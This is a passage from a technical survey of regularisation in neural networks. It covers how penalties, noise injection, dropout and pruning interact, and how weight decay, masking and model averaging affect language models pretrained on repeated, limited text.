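*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) gives a more general account. Litman and Guo divide the directions in which a network's outputs on the training examples, taken together, can change into a "signal channel", where training has reduced the error, and a "reservoir", where it has not. They prove that label noise in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction, because training changes test predictions only through the signal channel.

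In the linear problem with 50 weights and 100 examples, least squares can fit only 50 of the 100 directions in the targets, so label noise in the other 50 remains as training error and does no harm. As the number of weights approaches 100, more of the noise enters the signal channel, where it does great damage along directions with small eigenvalues. Litman and Guo describe double descent as noise moving into and out of the signal channel as the model's size changes.

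The theory still holds when the network's features change a lot during training, unlike theories of the lazy regime. In a test, the matrix that describes how training examples influence one another drifted by up to 4.8 times its original size. The formula still predicted the change in test outputs from the change in training outputs with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. The theory is exact for squared error and continuous gradient descent. But the two groups depend on the whole path of a training run, so it is easier to use the theory to explain a result afterwards than to choose a network's width in advance.

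Litman and Guo's rule filters noise during training by updating a weight only if the square of its average gradient in a batch exceeds the variance of that gradient across examples, divided by the batch size minus one. In a batch of 65 examples, the average gradient must be more than one eighth of the standard deviation. If the gradient varies too much between examples, the weight stays the same. Added to the Adam optimiser, the rule made grokking five times as fast and reduced memorisation in networks trained to solve physical equations. It limits variance without removing weights, adding a penalty or injecting noise.

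## Combining the routes

Designers often combine two or three routes, for example weight decay with dropout, or weight decay followed by pruning. The routes may reduce the same part of the error, reduce different parts, or counteract each other.

### Penalties before pruning

Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights, and a penalty can change which weights are smallest. Suppose two weights do not interact, the first equal to 1 with curvature 0.4 and the second equal to 0.5 with curvature 2. Magnitude pruning deletes the second, which raises the training error by 0.25, although deleting the first would raise it by only 0.2. Weight decay with λ = 1 shrinks the weights to 0.29 and 0.33, so magnitude pruning now deletes the first, which raises the training error less than deleting the second would.

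In general, weight decay leaves a weight of size h|w*|/(h + λ). Magnitude pruning therefore ranks the weights by |w*| when λ is very small and by h|w*| when λ is very large. The Optimal Brain Damage score, h w*²/2, gives the same ranking as |w*|√h, which lies between the two. A moderate penalty thus partly corrects magnitude pruning's neglect of curvature, but an excessive one overcorrects.

When weights can replace each other, weight decay works against pruning. In the earlier example with interacting weights of 1 and 0.5, weight decay with λ = 0.2 raised the smaller weight to 0.59. An absolute-value penalty of the same strength lowers both weights by 0.05. At λ = 1.9 it reduces the smaller weight to zero, but it also halves the larger one.

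Williams (1994), in *Bayesian Regularisation and Pruning using a Laplace Prior*, showed that an absolute-value penalty makes a separate ranking of the weights unnecessary. At a minimum of the penalised cost, the slope of the training error has size λ along every nonzero weight and is smaller than λ along every weight at zero, so the penalty sets a single cut-off.

Williams also set λ from the data, as the average squared error divided by the average absolute weight. This works only if the program stops counting deleted weights. Suppose 100 weights have a total absolute size of 20, and 60 of them are zero. The average is 0.2 over all 100 weights but 0.5 over the remaining 40, so counting all 100 would make λ 2.5 times too large and penalise the remaining weights too strongly.

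Pruning can also add to the benefit of early stopping. In further work on Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993) found that the method reduced test error below that of a large network stopped at its lowest validation error. Optimal Brain Damage did not, and they attributed this to the retraining it needs after each cut, which they interpreted as putting noise back into the system.

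### A penalty on the number of weights

The most direct penalty for pruning is the L₀ penalty, which is λ times the number of nonzero weights. It does not shrink the weights that remain, but it has no useful gradient for training, and a network with p weights has 2^p subsets to compare. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, made the penalty trainable by adding noise, which combines all three routes in one cost function.

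They write each weight as w̃z, where z is a random gate that is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the average error over the gates plus λ times the sum of the probabilities. For a single weight with curvature h and unpenalised value w*, the cost is

½h[π(w̃ − w*)² + (1 − π)w*²] + λπ

The best w̃ is w*, whatever the value of π. Substituting it gives

½h w*² − π(½h w*² − λ)

which is a straight line in π. The best gate is therefore always open if ½h w*² exceeds λ and always closed if it does not. Since ½h w*² is the Optimal Brain Damage score, λ acts as a threshold on that score. The noise helps the search during training and disappears at the optimum.

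Gradient descent still cannot adjust π through a gate that jumps between 0 and 1, so Louizos and colleagues use a smoother gate with an adjustable location a:

- Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and compute s = S((log(u/(1 − u)) + a)/β), where S(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and β = 2/3.
- Stretch s from the interval (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1).
- Set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The gate can now be exactly 0, exactly 1 or a value in between, so the error has a slope with respect to a. The probability of a nonzero gate has a simple formula, S(a + 1.6) for these settings. After training, a fixed gate replaces the random one.

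| Location a | Share of training draws with a nonzero gate | Gate in the final network |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1 |

A gate closes permanently only when a falls below about −2.4, and at that value the gate is still nonzero in 31% of training draws. A network could therefore have 60% of its gates closed at any moment during training and still keep every weight when training ends.

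Louizos and colleagues tested the gates on a wide residual network, replacing dropout in its usual layers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the test errors were 4.00% and 21.18% without dropout, 3.89% and 18.85% with dropout, and 3.83% and 18.75% with gates. Doubling λ raised the errors with gates to 3.93% and 19.04%. The gates did about as well as dropout, since differences of 0.06 and 0.10 points are too small to show an improvement, and they also reduced computation.

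The gates were less reliable in larger experiments. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reports more than 4,000 experiments on a translation model and on ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. On the translation model, the gates did well at low and moderate sparsity, while magnitude pruning was best at high sparsity and trained 1.24 times faster. On ResNet-50, hundreds of runs with gates either kept full accuracy and removed nothing, or removed weights and did little better than random guessing. Gale and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a wide residual network and found sparsity during training but none in the final network, as one would expect from the table.

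Some later users keep the penalty but drop most of the noise. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses the gates to obtain material models with few parameters, which are easier to interpret. It draws random gates only in the first training pass and computes fixed gates after that.

### Pruning a network trained with noise

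Sietsma and Dow (1991), whom Bishop cited in support of input noise, also tested pruning. They removed hidden units whose output stayed constant over the training examples or duplicated that of another unit. When they trained networks on noisy inputs and then pruned them to the fewest units that could do the task, the small networks generalised worse than larger ones. This is probably because a network needs more units to give the right answer for inputs near each training example than for the example alone. Pruning based only on the clean examples may therefore remove units the network needs for nearby inputs.

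Noise on the hidden units creates a different problem when combined with magnitude pruning. Suppose M units carry the same signal, each with independent noise of variance η². Splitting an output weight c evenly among them adds c²η²/M to the average error, compared with c²η² for one unit, so training with noise favours many small weights. With ten units, each weight is c/10, and magnitude pruning may delete several even though together they carry the whole signal.

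Adding noise to a network's weights can have the same effect as pruning. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras (2001), in *Architecture-Independent Approximation of Functions*, trained networks with 6 and 12 hidden units on 30 noisy samples of the function sin(x₁ + x₂). They used a formula for the average effect of weight noise instead of drawing the noise at random, with a strength equal to half the noise variance. Four hidden units remained at a strength of 0.0066, three from 0.013 to 0.026, two from 0.033 to 0.046, and one at higher strengths. The two networks ended with the same remaining weights, apart from their signs, at every strength from 0.0066 upwards except one, where the smaller network was stuck in a local minimum.

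The noise level thus set the network's effective size, provided the network was large enough and trained for long enough. But the number of surviving units was not always a good measure of complexity. In another experiment with 25 samples, one nearly linear unit appeared five times in the 6-unit network and eleven times in the 12-unit one. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras explain that splitting such a unit into smaller copies leaves the fit unchanged and reduces the noise penalty. A designer can shrink the network by merging the copies and adding up their contributions, but deleting them would damage the fit.

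### Learning a noise level for each weight

In *Variational Dropout Sparsifies Deep Neural Networks*, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov (2017) use noise to prune weights. During training, they multiply each weight θ by 1 + √α ε, where ε is a standard Gaussian random number. The noise level α corresponds to a dropout rate δ through α = δ/(1 − δ), so α = 1 matches a rate of 50% and α = 19 a rate of 95%. Each weight has its own α, which training adjusts along with θ. The loss function includes a penalty that falls as α rises, which favours more noise on any weight that is not needed to fit the data.

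The linear problem shows which weights these are. For one weight with curvature h, least-squares value w* and label noise σ², the best θ is w*/(1 + α), the same shrinkage as with dropout. With this θ, the increase in error, divided by σ², is

½S × α/(1 + α), where S = h w*²/σ²

When α is large, the penalty is about 1/(2α), so the total is approximately

S/2 + (1 − S)/(2α)

If S is below 1, the total keeps falling as α grows, and the weight disappears. The best α is finite when S is above 1. For S = 2 it is about 1.8, which shrinks the weight to 36% of w*. The cut-off at h w*² = σ² is the rule for dropping a direction in the linear problem, with the estimated weight in place of the true one. Because the estimate includes label noise, about a third of useless weights would have S above 1 and be kept, though most would shrink a lot.

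After training, Molchanov and colleagues deleted every weight whose dropout rate exceeded about 95%, usually without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-like network kept one weight in 48, and its error stayed at 7.3%. On MNIST, a small fully connected network kept one weight in 68, and its error rose from 1.64% to 1.92%. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, networks with ordinary dropout memorised them, but variational dropout removed every weight, leaving a network that predicted a constant.

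Variational dropout depends on the other routes. Larger networks that started from random weights lost many weights before they had learned anything useful. Molchanov and colleagues therefore trained the VGG-like network with ordinary dropout and a squared penalty before switching to variational dropout's loss function. In Gale and colleagues' comparison, variational dropout matched magnitude pruning on ResNet-50 at most levels of sparsity and beat it at the highest, but did worse on the translation model at 80% sparsity and above.

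### Pruning as a form of noise

Deleting a weight disturbs a network as noise does, but permanently. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, asked whether this disturbance explains why pruned networks often generalise better. They defined the instability of a pruning step as the share of test accuracy lost immediately afterwards. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, is an instability of 0.25.

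In one pruning study, whole filters (groups of weights that detect one feature) were removed from image classifiers in several rounds, and each configuration was trained ten times on CIFAR-10. Every configuration removed the same share of parameters, 42% in VGG11 and 46% in ResNet18, but they differed in which filters they removed and how many at a time. Less stable pruning, which disturbed the networks more, led to higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and final accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Removing the largest filters was more disruptive than removing the smallest and gave better results.

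Correlations like these could have another cause, so Bartoldson and colleagues also tested temporary deletion. They set the filters to zero for 50 training batches and then let them resume learning, and final accuracy was almost the same as with permanent removal. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights also helped when it lasted for 1,105 batches. Compared with the correlations, these results are stronger evidence that the gain did not require a smaller network. In Jin and Carbin's experiments on clean labels, a smaller parameter count did not explain the gain either.

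The benefit of removing filters had limits, and the benefit of noise has similar ones. Removing the largest filters in bigger steps reduced the final accuracy, as did removing all the targeted small or random filters in one step. In ResNet18, removing the largest filters was no longer better than removing the smallest when the total cut rose from 46% to 59%.

Hassibi and Stork's results favour the opposite strategy of disturbing the network as little as possible, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Spare capacity probably explains the difference. Hassibi and Stork's networks were small, so a bad cut could remove a weight that the task required. Bartoldson and colleagues cut only a moderate share of much larger networks, which recovered within a few epochs.

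### Noise together with a penalty

Input noise and weight decay have the same effect in a linear model, so their strengths add up to λ + nη². Tuning each separately and then using both would double the best penalty. In the linear problem with weights (1, 1, 1), this raised the error from 7.50 to 8.03.

Dropout and weight decay overlap less, because dropout's penalty depends on the inputs. In classifiers this penalty can stay bounded while the weights grow, as Long showed, so limiting weight size can add a constraint that dropout lacks. In their full 2014 account of dropout, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues recommended combining it with a cap on the length of the weight vector entering each hidden unit, which allowed large learning rates without letting the weights grow too large.

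Neither a penalty nor noise helps much when the network has nothing to overfit. *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1996) analysed a network that learns to imitate another of the same size and sees each example only once. The noise was in the targets or in the hidden units of the network that produced them, so it was not injected noise. Weight decay never improved the result or sped up training, which Saad and Solla attributed to the absence of a fixed training set.

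Weight decay even did harm early in training. The hidden units all learn the same thing at first and specialise only after a long plateau. A small amount of label noise shortened this plateau, but weight decay lengthened it and, above a certain strength, prevented specialisation entirely. Label noise also left a final error proportional to σ² times the learning rate, but lowering the learning rate over time could remove it. *Dynamics of Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets and Noisy Teachers* (Coolen and Mace, 1999) extended the theory to training that reuses the same examples, where overfitting can occur.

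Noise and a penalty can also have separate roles in the same cost function. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, proved that weight noise combined with weight decay approximates Bayesian inference, which gives the weights a probability distribution instead of single values. They keep the noise after training and run the network several times on each input, so that the spread of the predictions indicates how uncertain the predictions are. If training also adjusts the noise level, it tends to reduce it to zero, because noise raises the training error near a minimum. Yuan and colleagues therefore include an optional term that rewards larger noise. The penalty on α in variational dropout has the same function.

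### A common measure for noise and pruning

Arpit (2026), in *TPV*, compares different disturbances by how much they change a network's predictions. Test prediction variance, or TPV, is the average squared change in the output when the weights of a trained network move by small random amounts. For small changes δ_i it is approximately

Σ_i Σ_j (average of ∂f/∂w_i × ∂f/∂w_j) × (average of δ_i δ_j)

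The first factor depends only on the trained network and the inputs, and the second only on the type of disturbance. Unlike variance as used so far, TPV does not compare networks trained on different samples.

For example, suppose the model with the two interacting weights of 1 and 0.5 is linear, and the slopes of its output with respect to these weights have an average square of 2 each and an average product of 1.8. Independent noise of variance η² on both weights gives a TPV of 4η². Deleting the smaller weight gives a mean squared change in the output of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, the same as noise with η² = 0.125. If the other weight rises by 0.45 to compensate, the mean squared change is only 0.095, equivalent to noise with η² ≈ 0.024.

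The comparison between noise and pruning is inexact. Arpit splits the expected test error into TPV and a squared bias, which requires disturbances that average to zero. Pruning always moves a weight to zero, so it can also shift the predictions in a consistent direction. Even so, a label-free pruning score that Arpit derived from the theory matched or beat seven other methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

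Arpit then varied weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which trains a classifier towards a probability slightly below 1 for the correct answer. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, strengthening any one of the three at first reduced both test loss and TPV, which was measured on a single trained network. Beyond a certain point, strengthening it further traded variance for bias as usual. TPV kept falling, but test loss rose because the networks could no longer fit the pattern.

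In another experiment, Arpit drew five random combinations of the three settings and trained residual networks of several sizes with each. Ranking the combinations by TPV gave the same order as ranking them by test loss among networks with a low training loss, but the reverse order among networks with a high training loss. A similar test with 10% wrong labels used four pre-trained image networks and five combinations for each. Lower TPV went with higher validation accuracy within each network, but the relationship was weaker across networks.

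Arpit computed these rankings from training inputs alone. In 324 synthetic set-ups, TPV was nearly the same on training and test inputs when the training set had 1,000 examples, but not when it had ten. A designer could therefore use the measure to compare combinations without held-out data, as long as the networks fit their training data well.

### Retuning after a change

When a designer changes the strength of one route, the best settings for the others usually change too. The linear problem with weights (1, 1, 1) and h = (100, 10, 1) gives exact figures. Dropout at rate δ combined with weight decay multiplies the least-squares weight by

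h/(h/(1 − δ) + λ)

The table shows the best λ for several dropout rates, and the cost of leaving λ at 4, its best value without dropout.

| Dropout rate | Best λ | Error at the best λ | Error at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 7.67 | 7.74 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 8.22 | 8.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 10.68 | 11.28 |

Dropout only raises the error here, because weight decay is the ideal method for equal weights. When the two are combined, the more dropout shrinks the weights, the less the weight decay penalty should shrink them.

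Neural networks need similar adjustments to the strength of their penalties. When Louizos and colleagues combined gates with weight decay, they divided the weight-decay coefficient by 0.7 in the gated layers to match a network with 30% dropout. With simple on–off gates, the penalty applies to a weight only while its gate is open, so a gate open 70% of the time would otherwise reduce the average penalty by 30%. A narrow random-feature model also needs a smaller penalty λ than a wide one to make the same average predictions.

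Earlier work had found that the gain from pruning depends on whether the penalty is squared or absolute, so Bartoldson and colleagues left penalties out of their main experiments. They also expected pruning to help more in networks with less regularisation. When they added weight decay and randomly cropped and flipped the training images, less stable pruning still gave better results than more stable pruning.

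An experiment that adds one technique to an already tuned network can underrate it. If the baseline has the best λ for training without dropout, adding dropout without retuning λ shrinks the weights too much. Tuning everything together takes many more runs, as does tuning several λs. A compromise that needs fewer runs is to fix the network size and the noise level first and then retune λ.

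## Tests on language models trained on limited text

A language model that sees plentiful text only once has little chance to overfit, but new text may run short. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, cite estimates that the computation spent on training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%. The simplest way to use the spare computation is data repetition, or training a model on the same text several times. Each full pass is called an epoch.

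### Why repetition brings overfitting back

During the first pass through the training text, every batch is new to the model, so its loss on the batch is a fair estimate of its loss on unseen text. From the second pass onwards, the model can lower its training loss by memorising particular sentences, which does not help with new text. What it memorises depends on which documents the sample includes, so memorising adds variance.

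Models trained on limited text can also memorise more of it. A common rule for one-pass training is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 200 million tokens has seven parameters per token, which means it has about 1/140 of the recommended text.

Kim and colleagues trained models on that amount of web text. With 300 million parameters and ordinary settings, the loss on held-out text was lowest after eight passes through the data. Further passes lowered the training loss but raised the held-out loss. The losses are average cross-entropies per token. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 3.75 corresponds to about 43 tokens and a loss of 3.43 to about 31.

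### Larger models need more weight decay

Kim and colleagues first trained models of four sizes with the usual weight decay of 0.1, tuning the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each size. Even so, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million, and a tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1. The best loss was about 3.75.

They then tuned the weight decay as well. The loss now fell steadily as model size increased, and the best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value. The table also gives the average accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions, with a standard error of about 0.7 points for each average.

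| Parameters | Best weight decay | Passes at that decay | Accuracy at decay 0.1 (%) | Accuracy at best decay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 | 54.1 | 60.7 |

Adding parameters did not improve accuracy with the usual weight decay. It did with the best weight decay, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

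For the three smaller models, the best weight decay doubles when the number of parameters doubles. It falls as the amount of text grows, and stays near 0.8 when parameters and text grow together. The best λ for linear regression with Gaussian inputs follows the same pattern if the training error is averaged over the examples, although AdamW's weight decay is a different quantity.

One penalty value does not work for all model sizes. When Kim and colleagues used 0.8, the best value for the smallest model, at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. A developer who tuned the penalty on a small model and kept it for a large one could wrongly conclude that the large model was too big for the data.

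The 1.4-billion model had an unusual shape, with 16 layers against 24 in the 600-million model, and this might have explained its poor result at the usual decay. Kim and colleagues therefore trained two more models, of 1.5 and 3.2 billion parameters, with consistent proportions. Without strong decay, models of this size still overfitted. With it, their losses stayed close to a curve fitted to the first four sizes:

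L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. At 3.2 billion parameters, the curve is only about 0.015 above its limit of 3.43, and it missed the measured loss by 0.008. The limit is therefore a rough estimate, and repeating the fit with other random seeds moved it by up to 0.02.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues also trained copies of the 300-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training text. They averaged the copies' logits, the scores from which a model computes its probabilities for the next token. Averaging three copies, with 900 million parameters in total, gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. With more copies, the loss approached 3.34.

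The bias–variance decomposition for cross-entropy explains this result, because averaging the logits gives the same kind of average prediction that the decomposition uses. The expected loss of one copy therefore equals the loss from averaging infinitely many copies plus the variance between copies. Averaging K copies leaves about 1/K of that variance, and the measured excess loss shrank at close to this rate.

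Training each copy for twice as many passes with half the weight decay made it worse alone but better as part of a large average. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Training of each copy | Loss of one copy | Estimated loss of infinitely many | Variance between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 passes, weight decay 1.6 | 3.58 | 3.34 | 0.24 |
| 32 passes, weight decay 0.8 | 3.71 | 3.27 | 0.44 |

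The longer training and weaker penalty let each copy fit the text more closely, which lowers the bias but nearly doubles the variance. Averaging K copies divides the variance by K and leaves the bias unchanged. The loss is then about 3.34 + 0.24/K with the original settings and 3.27 + 0.44/K with the new ones, so the new settings give a lower loss when there are more than about three copies. For eight of the overfitted copies the formula gives 3.33, and the measured loss was 3.32. The same adjustment worked at nearly every combination of model size and text that Kim and colleagues tried, except the most overparameterised one, 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens, where halving the weight decay did not help.

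The variance in the table comes only from starting weights and text order. All the copies read the same 200 million tokens, so the remaining loss of 3.27 still includes variance from that particular sample, along with bias and the unpredictability of language. Comparing the losses of separate runs would not have revealed the variance between copies, because the loss had a standard deviation of only 0.008 between runs. Yet the copies' predictions differed enough that averaging them lowered the loss by 0.24.

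Kim and colleagues explain the gain differently. In their theory, text contains several useful features for each prediction. A single model learns only some of them, and independent copies learn different ones. The two explanations are compatible, since learning different features is one way for predictions to vary between runs. Both also fit a further experiment, in which ten models trained jointly as parts of one large model did only 0.02 better than a single model. The gain therefore requires separate training, not just more parameters.

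Averaging the weights instead of the predictions failed. Accuracy on SciQ, one of the question sets, fell to about 25%, the same as guessing among four options, because separately trained models reach incompatible solutions. Weight averaging worked only for copies that started from the same trained model. In that experiment, Kim and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Extra weight decay did not help, but averaging the predictions of eight copies raised the average score on three mathematics tests from 35.8% to 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens.

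Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had the eight copies of the 300-million-parameter model generate new text and trained one model of the same size on a mixture of generated and real text. This model reached a loss of 3.36, keeping 83% of the gain from averaging. Its best weight decay was 0.1, the usual value, because the generated text had greatly enlarged the training set and there was less overfitting to prevent.

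### What strong weight decay costs

Strong weight decay has a cost when text is plentiful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this cost together with the benefit. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion different tokens, for up to 16 passes. They summarised the losses with the three-term formula already used for pruned language models, plus a fourth term for overfitting:

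L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first three terms treat repeated text as if it were new. The last term is the cost of overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per token.

At a weight decay of 0.1, this formula accounts for 95% of the variation in loss among the runs with repetition. An earlier formula by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in which repeated text gradually loses its value but never does harm, accounts for 58%. The new formula also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs better than theirs did.

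Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants separately for four values of weight decay. The table shows the loss calculated from each set of constants for a model with 500 million parameters after eight passes over 200 million tokens.

| Weight decay | Loss if all 1.6 billion tokens were new | Cost of overfitting | Loss after eight passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.40 | 3.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | 3.18 |
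| 1.0 | 3.02 | 0.12 | 3.15 |
| 3.0 | 3.47 | 0.01 | 3.48 |

A stronger penalty reduces the loss due to overfitting at every step, but beyond 0.5 it clearly raises the loss the model would have on new text. This resembles the trade-off in the shrunken average, although the formula does not measure bias or variance directly. The best value here is 1.0. With 400 million tokens, a weight decay of 3.0 was never the best choice in the range of computation studied.

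The formula also implies that a larger network overfits less when the text and the total training computation are fixed. That computation is proportional to N × U × (1 + R), so N(1 + R) is a constant K. The overfitting term then equals P(K − N)/U, which falls as N grows. A larger model overfits more with each repeat, but the same computation allows fewer repeats, and the second effect is stronger. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 250 million tokens. A model with 280 million parameters trained for 12 passes had a perplexity of 25.3, and one with 700 million parameters trained for five passes, using about the same computation, had 22.9.

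Stronger weight decay makes additional passes more useful. With 250 million tokens and twice that budget, the best plan at a weight decay of 0.1 was a model with 3 billion parameters and two passes, which reached a perplexity of 23.1. At a weight decay of 1.0, the best plan was a model with 1 billion parameters and six passes, which reached 20.3. With 500 million tokens and a small budget, the advantage disappeared, and the perplexities were 18.5 at the usual decay and 18.8 at the strong one.

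### Dropout in a single pass

Dropout also does harm when there is nothing to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, compared dropout rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 in language models trained on one pass of text. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which predict the next word.

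The models without dropout had the lowest held-out loss. They also did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Higher dropout rates gave worse results. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training, which other researchers had proposed to prevent underfitting, was also worse than using none.

Dropout has little variance to remove when a model makes only a single pass over the data. Liu, Bauer and Manning later fine-tuned the BERT models on small sets of questions for more than one pass, and they used dropout for all the models.

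### Replacing and masking words

Another form of noise injection, possible with text, changes some of the input words but not the words to be predicted. As with Gaussian noise on numerical inputs, the model trains on a different version of each example on every pass.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested several versions of augmentation on a model with 150 million parameters, trained on 75 million tokens with weak weight decay (0.033). They trained for at least 100 passes over the data and recorded the lowest held-out loss reached during training.

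| Change to the training text | Lowest loss | Pass at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| 5% of tokens replaced at random | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% of tokens replaced at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| 15% of tokens masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 30% of tokens masked | 3.923 | 40 |

Masking replaces a token with a blank symbol, while random replacement swaps in another token from the vocabulary. Replacement worked better at equal rates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the task being harder. Blanks mark where information is missing, but with replacement the model must infer from context which tokens are wrong. All of the noise delayed overfitting, so the model could make more passes over the data before its loss began to rise.

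They also altered the training task. Reversing half of the sequences lowered the loss to 3.910. Having the model predict a word further ahead lowered it to 3.870 when most targets were still the next word. When the model predicted each of the next five words equally often, the loss was 4.016, no better than with no change. A training task that differs too much from the final use adds bias, which can cancel the gain from lower variance. The best combination, which included a low rate of random replacement, reached 3.805.

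In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much masking adds when weight decay is already strong. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 million tokens and tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data for each size. They then added a second term to the training loss, for predicting the same text from a randomly masked copy, and kept every other setting unchanged.

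Strong weight decay produced most of the improvement, lowering the loss of the 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. Masking lowered the loss by a further 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. These gains are small, but masking helped at every size in each of five matched pairs of runs. The gains also increase with model size, as one would expect if larger models have more variance left to remove. On computer code, with no new tuning, masking lowered the loss by 0.008 to 0.020. Xu and colleagues estimate that for very large models, masking helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text.

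The gains on other tests are less certain. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 45.1% to 55.3%, but the model without masking had scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The gain of 2.2 points on SciQ is about the size of its uncertainty. However, Xu and colleagues kept the weight decay they had tuned without masking. If noise partly replaces the weight penalty, as it does in the linear problem, slightly weaker decay might have increased the gain.

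Earlier work had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, overfit repeated text less than ordinary models that predict the next word. That comparison used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds. Xu and colleagues found the same advantage at this setting, with a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one, both with 257 million parameters. With strong decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. The losses of the two kinds are not strictly comparable, because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on the true one, but most of the apparent advantage came from too weak a penalty on the ordinary model.

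### Why the noise results are hard to compare

Random replacement gained 0.174 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, while masking gained at most about 0.03 in those of Xu and colleagues. This difference is little evidence about which noise is better. Masking gained 0.105 in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so most of the gap must come from the set-ups. Chen and colleagues probably saw larger gains because their weak decay left more variance for the noise to remove.

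The studies also differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues recorded the lowest loss during training, without the usual reduction of the learning rate at the end, while Xu and colleagues recorded the final loss. Chen and colleagues put the noise in the only copy of the text the model saw, whereas Xu and colleagues kept a clean copy alongside the masked one. The studies also used different amounts of text and different model sizes. A direct test would use random replacement with a retuned weight decay.

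AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the same weight decay value has different effects at different learning rates. For each run, the table gives the shrinkage per step at the highest learning rate and the number of steps a weight would take to halve at that rate if only weight decay acted on it.

| Experiment | Weight decay | Learning rate | Shrinkage per step | Steps to halve |
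|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.0006 | 0.002% | 35,000 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, usual decay | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.002% | 35,000 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong decay | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.02% | 3,500 |
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million parameters, usual decay | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 7,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, 300 million parameters, best decay | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.48% | 140 |

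Kim and colleagues' best setting shrinks the weights 24 times as fast as the "strong" setting of Lovelace and colleagues, although its weight decay is only 1.6 times as large. In both studies, limited text called for more decay than usual, but a developer cannot copy a value from one to the other.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In every layer, it replaces one large block of the network with several smaller blocks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to those with the highest scores. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, which are those used for one token, and the total number of parameters can be several times larger. With plentiful text, this design gives a lower loss for the same computation.

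Overfitting in a sparse model could depend on its total number of parameters or only on the active ones, which it uses for a given token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* with models of 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters, and up to 8.5 billion in total. They compared each with a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Each model read a fixed number of tokens, about 20 per active parameter, so more repetition meant less unique text. For example, a model with 80 million active parameters read 1.6 billion tokens, which at 32 repetitions meant 50 million unique tokens.

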